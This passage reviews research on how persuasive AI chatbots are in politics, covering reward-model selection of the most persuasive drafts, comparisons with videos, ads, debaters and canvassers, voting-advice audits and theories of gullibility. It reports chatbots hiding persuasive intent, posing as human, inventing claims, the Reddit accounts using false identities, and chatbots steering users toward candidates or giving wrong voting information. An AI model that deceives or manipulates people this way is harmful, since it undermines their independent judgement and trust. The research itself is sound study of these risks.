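The team trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this addition, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A persuader without much money could therefore match what a leading company sold a year earlier, without that company's safeguards.

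Model size affected persuasion less than how developers trained and instructed the model. GPT-4.5 is thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, but it was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o (10.5 points to 11.8). Personal information helped little, so there is limited support so far for fears that AI will exploit each voter's weaknesses.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. When the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The team did not randomise the number of claims directly, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion. Lin's test makes a causal link more likely, because its chatbots were less persuasive when they couldn't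 use facts.

Supplying this information made the chatbots less accurate. The fact-checking model rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. Perhaps a model runs out of accurate claims when it has to produce 25 in nine minutes. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the team told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

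Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the average chatbot, and three in ten of its claims would be inaccurate. At 0.3 points a claim, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 points of its 6.5-point lead over the average chatbot.

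A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change. This is close to the third that remained in the American election experiment. The effect lasted much longer than the effect of the Perry television ads, which disappeared within a week.

### Chatbots that did no better than a video

Chen, Kalla and colleagues at Yale (2025) reached a less dramatic result in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which compared chatbots with videos in the same experiment. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to one of four groups. One watched an unrelated video, and another watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why undocumented students should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The other two discussed the same policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet,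 which presented itself as an AI to one group and as a human to the other.

Claude and the teacher's video were about equally persuasive, moving people by 0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point index of three immigration questions. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, a little over 40 percent smaller. It made no difference whether Claude claimed to be human. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the ads, which did slightly better on one of the two measures.

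Claude was persuasive in these experiments. It raised support for the college policy by about 13 percentage points, and so did the video, which the researchers had chosen because it worked well in earlier research. Lin's team compared its chatbots with presidential ads, which have to persuade people who already know the candidates. Much of the apparent conflict comes from this difference in comparisons, because a chatbot can easily beat an average presidential ad and still only match a good policy video.

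The instructions probably mattered too. Chen and colleagues based theirs on training materials for deep canvassing and similar conversations, and told Claude to build rapport, show compassion and use simple language. In the British study, telling the model to imitate deep canvassing worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Claude also wrote only 258 to 281 words in the median conversation, not much more than the 200-word message that was the weaker option in the British study. If an instruction to use facts had raised Claude's 13-point effect by 27 percent, the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, Claude would have reached about 16.5 points and beaten the teacher.

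It is less clear whether a different model would have done better. The British study tested no version of Claude, but it found a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o, so the choice of model could matter as much as the instructions. These results also don't show how a chatbot compares with a skilled person in conversation, because viewers can't converse with a video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) made that comparison and found that AI was more persuasive.

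### Signing a petition

Most of these studies measured opinions, but campaigns need people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models try to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and pig welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

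In September 2025, researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 8,000 people. Those who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who talked to one about a neutral topic. In March 2026, with 9,950 people and models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was 19.7 points. The chatbots also increased donations from a small bonus, but only by a few pence.

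Surprisingly, success at changing opinions did not predict success at winning signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the 2025 experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in 2026. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because with eight strategies anything below about 0.7 could be due to chance, and the strategies hardly differed in how many signatures they won. The instruction to use facts gives clearer evidence, since it was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model mix all the strategies.

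Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The chatbots got sympathisers to act, much as canvassers get existing supporters to the polls.

This limits what a campaign can learn from the earlier experiments. The model, instruction or format that changes opinions most in a survey might not be the best at producing votes or donations, and may not even be better than average. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting. It takes a minute, and participants did it straight after the conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how a conversation would affect voting weeks later.

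### The price of a conversation

Experiments on paid volunteers skip the hardest part of the job. Chen and colleagues tried to include it by estimating the cost of each persuaded voter. Their estimates follow this formula:

$$\text{cost per vote} = \frac{c}{e \times d}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one ad view or one conversation, $e$ is the effect in the survey experiment, and $d$ is the share of that effect that survives in real life. They set $e$ at 5 percentage points for both videos and chatbots, roughly the gain in support for the college policy that remained after five weeks. The table's rows on the median expert and on half the effect surviving are calculated from their figures.

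| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Share of effect that survives | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad, lowest expert guess | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Video ad, median expert guess | $0.05 | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by a Meta ad | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, same ad, half the effect survives | $3.68 | 50% | $147 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
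| Chatbot, people on a paid survey site | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a chatbot might win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a video, but their assumptions favour the chatbot. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey, and used the lowest answer. They assumed that a chatbot's full effect would survive, although participants recruited through Meta engaged less in their conversations than those from the survey site.

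At the experts' median guess, video ads are far cheaper. But the lowest guess could be right, because it matches the discount that Hewitt and colleagues had to use for television ads. Chatbots should also lose less of their effect, since someone typing replies is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to end. The ranges for both methods are wide enough that either could be cheaper. Counting the effects as "votes" is also generous, since the experiments measured support for a policy.

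Price matters less than the number of people willing to talk to a chatbot. The Meta ad that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, or one in 113, wrote the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million people, half of American adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues suspect even this is too high, because a university ran the ad and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

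### Texting in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. By its own count, one vendor handled more than 3 million texts and more than 35,000 conversations over the midterms, or about 12 conversations for every 1,000 texts. This is close to the response to the Meta ad, though a "conversation" could mean a single reply. If every conversation had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, together they would have produced about 1,750 votes.

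Voters also dislike the idea of AI outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a planned conversation about an important political issue to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. The conversation was meant either to inform or to persuade, and would be with either a human campaigner or a chatbot. In both countries people rated the chatbot as less acceptable than the human, more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and worse for public debate. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns.

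Distaste does not always keep people away, however. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found these penalties on five of their six measures, but not on willingness to take part in the conversation. Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so it measured only a first reaction to the idea. The objection seems to fade once people are talking, since Claude was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or claimed to be human. The damage to trust may be the larger problem for a campaign that sends 100 texts for each conversation it gets.

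### Voters who ask first

Some voters turn to AI without being contacted first. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8 percent, from the Pew Research Center, to 40 percent, from a survey by two civic groups that asked about it differently. Even 8 percent is about 21 million people, some 600 times the number of conversations the texting vendor reported.

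Without instructions to persuade, ChatGPT still leaned slightly towards users' own parties when it could remember their past conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. In the four days before the vote, each user's account received the same questions with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The audit did not measure whether this difference affected anyone's opinion.

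In that audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A week after the election, the team asked whom the user should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Before the election, 78 percent of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

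Chatbots behaved very differently in longer conversations. In October 2026 researchers at Yale watched about 2,500 people who use chatbots every week look for information on their state's Senate race. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic newspaper report on the study, says that 36 percent asked for help in choosing a candidate. After users explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent, with Grok and Gemini in between. The Princeton audit sent fixed questions, so it would have missed advice that comes only after several turns. The Yale participants were regular chatbot users in an experiment about elections, so 36 percent is far too high for voters in general.

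Chatbots can also affect elections by giving people wrong information about how to vote. In October the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9 percent of chatbots' answers to such questions were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the testing had used a connection meant for developers, which may bypass some safeguards. The researchers said they had compared that connection with the ordinary website and got similar results.

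By late November 2026 nobody seems to have published a randomised test of whether AI conversations changed votes in the midterms. The audits recorded what chatbots told people and the vendor's figures count replies, but neither shows how people voted. A campaign could run such a test by having a chatbot text every voter in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official vote counts there with those in other precincts, as Pons did with doorstep visits in France.

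## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well chatbots and people persuade others in conversation. The people included four world champions of competitive debating and a team of professional canvassers, and AI moved opinion further than any group of them. It lost its lead over the best-prepared debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as people do. The revised version of November 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, includes a follow-up survey, which found that most of the change had gone five to ten months later, whether a person or a machine had caused it.

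### How the contest worked

The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment pitted AI against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters. The second brought the debaters back after coaching and also tested a slowed-down AI. The third used professional canvassers, and in the fourth, canvassers from the same firm raised money for charity.

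In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances before and after the conversation, using three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each stance included a drawback. One was that Britain should return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles, even if its museums lose exhibits and tourism income. Others concerned the monarchy, assisted suicide and the state pension age.

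Software randomly assigned each participant to chat with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political subject. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against the control chat, adjusting for participants' first answers. The control group also chatted with a partner and answered the questions twice, so neither of those can explain the effect.

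Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second turn. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. They had instructions to lead with information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British study of 707 issues.

### The human side

The researchers tried hard to find and motivate good persuaders. They ran a three-week, four-round tournament among 1,154 people from Prolific, and 87 of the best came back for the first experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which stances they could argue most persuasively, and every other human group then argued those same stances.

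Tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times the ratio of their effect to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. The four best persuaders in each group except the ordinary people also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The table gives effects in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Effect against control chat | AI's lead |
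|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice, in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 paid hours in all, half of them coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

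The AI's average effect was about 12.9 points. Its lead over the coached debaters comes from comparing them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Measured the same way, the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points, so coaching seems to have closed about a third of the gap, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did no better than survey-takers who had won an online tournament. Their experience was in asking strangers for money in person, which may not help much in a typed argument about pensions.

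Of the participants who opposed the stance before talking to an AI, 48 percent switched sides. The average shift was 12.9 points, which makes that figure less surprising, since someone who starts at 45 needs to move only a few points to cross the middle of the scale. But AI also had its largest advantage over humans among initial opponents. It led by 8.7 points among people who started at the 25th percentile of agreement and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th, who had less room to move.

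### No individual matched the AI's average

An average can hide a few very good persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments. That gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the returning debaters had one from before the coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

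A debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so luck affects these scores a lot. The estimates correct for luck by pulling each person's score towards their group's average, which also makes an exceptionally persuasive person harder to spot. Without the correction, three of the 318 scores were significantly higher than the AI's. If all 275 people had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 scores would have been significantly higher by chance.

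People within a group also differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Talent seems to matter little in a short typed chat. The result doesn't cover people who persuade through their voice, face or reputation, and the sample included no famous politicians or preachers.

### An AI held to human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. Over six turns, that is roughly 320 words from a debater and 1,760 from the AI. At 240 words a minute, reading the AI's replies would take about seven minutes, while a debater's partner would spend nine or ten minutes waiting for replies.

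The second experiment tried to narrow this gap from both sides. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, review their old conversations alongside how far each participant had moved, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19 percent longer and they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

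The researchers also slowed the AI down to a target of 92 seconds and 51 words per message, close to the debaters' own averages. The delay was easy to enforce, but language models don't obey word limits exactly, so each day the researchers gave each model a new target:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the data already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of the data, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

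The slowed AI did as well as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points worse than the AI at full speed. This is the most useful result of the four experiments for explaining why human persuaders achieve so little. Given the same number of words and the same time, the AI had no clear advantage over the best-prepared people. The coached debaters were writing about 61 words per message by then, so the AI may have been slightly better word for word. But most of the full-speed AI's lead came from how much it could write while its partner was still paying attention.

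In the Falling Walls interview *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Kobi Hackenburg describes slowing models down as a practical safeguard that companies and regulators could use. This would remove AI's lead over champion debaters who had 16 hours of paid preparation, but the AI would still be as persuasive as they were, and a company could run a million slow conversations at once.

### Facts, true or false

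Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text works because it contains more factual claims. An automated system picked out each checkable claim and looked it up on the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in average effect, and the link held whether or not the claims were accurate. Once they accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no significant difference.

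Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned from it by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much.

As in the earlier British study, the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own, so the results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Slowing the AI shortens its messages, makes its partner wait and reduces the number of facts it uses, and any of these changes could make it less persuasive. The 89 percent figure also describes a small number of group averages, only four of them human, and anything else that increases with message length would fit them about as well.

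The debaters' results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation. When the slowed AI made 12 claims instead of 37, it was 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss of about 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. At that rate they should have been about 3.6 points behind the slowed AI, but they tied with it. Perhaps they chose their few facts better, or responded more closely to what the other person had written. Lin's election experiments, in which chatbots persuaded less without facts, remain better evidence that facts matter at all. Researchers could test how much the number matters by comparing messages of equal length that contain few or many claims.

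The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the link between persuasion and facts reassuring. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion needs evidence, then what people can be talked into is limited by what someone can reasonably claim about the world. This limit depends on people being able to tell good evidence from bad during the conversation, but both accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion. The AI models also varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate than the human groups and others far less.

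### Pennies for Save the Children

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to the control chatbot, and could then give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation concretely achieves.

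One percentage point of the bonus is a penny. People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.4 pence more than the control group (interval 0.0 to 12.8), and people who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more (11.3 to 23.1). The paper's summary describes the AI as nearly three times as effective, which is the ratio of these two figures. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero or twice as large as estimated. The difference of 10.8 pence is more reliable, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

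Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that the paper substantially overstates this result, since gifts of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. AppcoUK's canvassers had raised about £36 per donor in their ordinary work. Giving away part of a bonus that arrived a minute ago is a much smaller decision, and people may make it differently.

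### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants, a median of ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments, five months for the third and four and a half for the fourth. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. People from the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

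The AI kept about 15 percent of its effect and the humans about 5 percent, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and it included only people who responded.

The effect probably shrank most early on. In the earlier British study, about 40 percent of it remained after a month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, about 1 percent would have been left after five months and practically nothing after ten, but a small part seems to last. If people's answers have a standard deviation of around 30 points, an effect of 1.9 points is about 0.06 standard deviations, close to the 0.08 that deep canvassing achieved in its larger door-to-door experiments.

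The fading seems to reflect a limit of the audience, since these persuaders had plenty of skill, information and time. Participants took in the arguments, but a few months later their views had moved most of the way back. Better persuaders changed views more at first but did not prevent the fading. The survey can't show whether participants forgot the arguments or heard the other side's, and strictly, only forgetting would count as a limit of the audience.

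Repeated conversations might change this. If a chatbot talked with the same person once a month, each conversation had an effect of 12.9 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survived to the next month, the effect would build up to 12.9 / (1 − 0.4), or about 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before the next. That estimate is probably too high, because each conversation would offer fewer new facts than the one before. Nobody has tested this. People who took part more than once in the same experiment discussed a different issue each time.

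### What a typed chat leaves out

Typing slowed the humans down, and the platform didn't allow persuaders to paste in prepared answers or start typing before their partner had replied. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds is about a quarter of ordinary speaking speed. Talking aloud, they could say around 240 words in that time, nearly as many as the AI wrote. Much of the AI's advantage in volume might disappear on the phone or at a front door, though a voice-based AI would still have more facts to hand. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video persuaded only slightly better than text, which suggests that showing a human face wouldn't be enough to match the AI.

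The human persuaders were also strangers. A friend, a priest or a union representative has a relationship to draw on. The revised paper acknowledges that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

Participants were paid about £12 an hour, or nearly £3 for 14 minutes, to argue with someone who wanted to change their mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy and getting people's attention is hard. The Meta advertisement, which led one viewer in 113 into a real conversation, supports his view. The researchers also write that how many people a message reaches tends to matter more than how persuasive it is.

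Linch puts current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships, grabbing attention and deceiving people. He gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to what he calls contrived experiments. His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and AI could be persuasive yet have little visible effect if it is seldom used to persuade.

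Some of his own evidence also points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts did better than 98 percent of real users, compared with the 78th percentile in a test where OpenAI's contractors rated the model's written arguments. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The forum's users read the replies without being paid, though they had come to have their views challenged. Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI for harm won't follow research ethics.

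Nobody argued the opposing side in the Hackenburg experiments, either. In an election, the other side would reach many of the same people, perhaps using the same model to argue for the opposite position. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides had equally good systems, influence could pass to the companies that build those systems, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

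## Do the limits lie in the audience or in the persuader?

A chatbot that beats champion debaters in a typed conversation may be about as persuasive as any persuader can be, or it may be an early version of something much stronger. Some psychologists expect people's defences to limit how persuasive chatbots can become. Some AI researchers reply that human persuaders never had the time or knowledge to find out how strong those defences are. Other researchers think a message's reach matters more than its persuasiveness.

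### Checking the speaker and the claim

People depend on what others tell them, but others sometimes gain by lying. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that communication could not have stayed worthwhile if listeners had no protection against lies. They conclude that the ability to communicate must have evolved together with the ability to judge what others say, which they call epistemic vigilance.

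Some of these checks test whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. A listener may trust Joan on Japanese prints, but trust her less when she is selling one. Other checks test whether the claim fits what the listener already believes. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Since medical training takes years, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. German soldiers checked a claim this way when they laughed at the leaflet that promised prisoners eggs for breakfast.

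Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, built *Not Born Yesterday* on this theory. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) later applied similar reasoning to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown because demand, not supply, limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, did most of the reading. They also calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for the net effect to favor misinformation, because reliable content is so much more common.

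They wrote before the chatbot experiments of 2024 to 2026, and they admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, which they considered entirely speculative.

### How gullible people are

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued instead that people believe what they hear by default and reject it only with further effort. He and his colleagues showed participants statements about invented Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to spend effort doubting these statements, because it didn't matter whether a Monishna was a star. When Hasson, Simmons and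 Todorov (2005) used statements whose falsehood would matter to a listener, participants no longer believed them automatically.

This reply helps to explain why chatbots move survey opinions so easily. A paid participant loses nothing by agreeing for a moment that Britain should return the Parthenon Marbles. On this view, people should give way readily when they have nothing to lose and be much more stubborn about their money, safety or loyalties. The small donations in the charity experiment and the fading of opinion changes within months fit that prediction, though forgetting would also explain the fading.

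Persuaders can exploit weak points in people's vigilance. People, including trained professionals, are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, and they judge whether a face looks trustworthy within a tenth of a second. They also take agreement among many speakers as a sign of truth, and that agreement is easy to fake. Neuroscience News describes experiments with "AIPasta", in which AI rewords a false claim many times so that the copies seem to come from different people. AIPasta made false claims look more widely believed than identical copies did. Among Republicans, it also raised belief in conspiracy theories about the election and the pandemic more than identical copies did. These results are evidence of gullibility, but mainly among people already inclined to agree.

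Argument can also get past a listener's defences. Sperber and colleagues note that a speaker who expects doubt can supply reasons that cohere with what the listener already believes, and listeners evolved to respond to good reasons. The vigilance theory therefore predicts that AI will persuade with plausible facts from an apparently honest source, much as the chatbots did. The theory has more trouble explaining why inaccurate claims were as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. But nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and Sperber and colleagues accept that listeners use only a small part of what they know to assess each one.

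The theory would be seriously weakened if adults could be led to change their behavior lastingly, and to their own detriment, by claims they could see were doubtful from a source they had no reason to trust. None of the chatbot experiments has come close to showing this.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out how far anyone could persuade a listener who reasons perfectly. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) has a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but he must by law report the full results, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

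The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows such a result is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to convict all 60.

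No strategy can do better. Averaged over all the results she might see, the judge's estimate of guilt has to equal the 0.3 she started with, because if she expected the evidence to raise it, she would have raised it already. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 0.5. If she convicts a share $c$ of defendants, those cases alone add at least $0.5c$ to the average, so

$$0.5c \le 0.3 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad c \le \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

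The prosecutor cannot win more than 60 convictions whatever he does, even if he runs a hundred more investigations or argues for a year.

But a persuader who doesn't know the listener can easily do much worse. Suppose the judge thinks only 25 percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor designs his test for a judge who thinks 30 percent are. A result that points to guilt raises her estimate only to 44 percent, so she acquits everyone. With a test designed for her, she would have convicted half. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. Robertson considers a judge who especially dreads convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor gains only if he doesn't underestimate her dread. Most campaigns have known little about each voter, so their past failures may be partly due to ignorance rather than the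 bound.

A real persuader can also break the model's rules. The table shows the most convictions possible per 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, when one assumption changes. The figures after the first row are calculated from the same example.

| What changes | Most convictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The judge wrongly believes that 40 percent of defendants are guilty | 77 |
| Pressure makes her convict when guilt is only 40 percent likely | 75 |
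| The prosecutor invents results and she doesn't suspect it | 100 |
| She thinks it 50 percent likely that he would report guilt whatever he found | 0 |

Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* covers cases like the second row, where persuader and listener start from different beliefs. A state that controls the schools can create such a difference. Kamenica (2019) separates providing information from changing people's incentives, as RTLM's threats did in Rwanda, so he would not call the third row persuasion.

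The judge's trust in the prosecutor makes the largest difference. She ignores all his reports once she thinks there is more than a three-in-seven chance that he would claim guilt whatever the evidence shows. If she trusts him completely, he can win every case by lying. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion about applying the model to AI, one participant objects that the model assumes truthfulness, and that getting an AI to be truthful is the harder problem.

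The chatbot experiments suggest that listeners also fall short of the model's ideal reasoning. A rational voter who learns that a chatbot supports Harris should expect it to choose the best points in her favour, so on average the voter should not move towards her. In Lin's American experiment, people moved towards whichever candidate the chatbot supported. Either both sides' arguments were better than voters had expected, or voters did not allow enough for the chatbot's one-sided choice of arguments.

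### What human persuaders lacked

The strongest reason to doubt that past failures reveal a limit of the audience is that persuaders could not give each listener much attention. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from about 2021, accepts the evolutionary argument that a stranger should find it hard to change people's important actions in a short conversation. But she thinks friends and partners probably influence people much more than any campaign does. No campaign can spend as much time with each voter as a friend or partner does, but an AI companion or assistant could do so with millions of people.

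Barnes also argues that persuasion is an easy skill to train, because a developer can ask people what they think straight after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg's team used to train the reward model that improved its chatbots. She concedes that these immediate answers are a poor measure of lasting belief.

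A persuader of this kind could win enough trust in one sitting for the person to come back for advice before the effect wore off, so it would not need to change their mind permanently. The fading that experiments find after a single conversation would then be less of an obstacle. Barnes estimated the chances that three kinds of persuasive AI would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. She gave 15 percent to an AI that most people would trust above other sources after one such encounter, even if warned that it might lie. She gave 30 percent each to a companion as influential as a charismatic partner and to an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check. She called these "very made-up numbers".

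Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, add that an AI doesn't tire and can draft many replies and send the most persuasive. Hackenburg's reward model later did this, with modest gains. Burtell and Woodside also point out that a doctor who wants a patient to exercise may wait months between appointments, while an AI could check in as often as works best. But they note that an AI has no body language or first-hand experience, and that people may distrust the company or government behind it.

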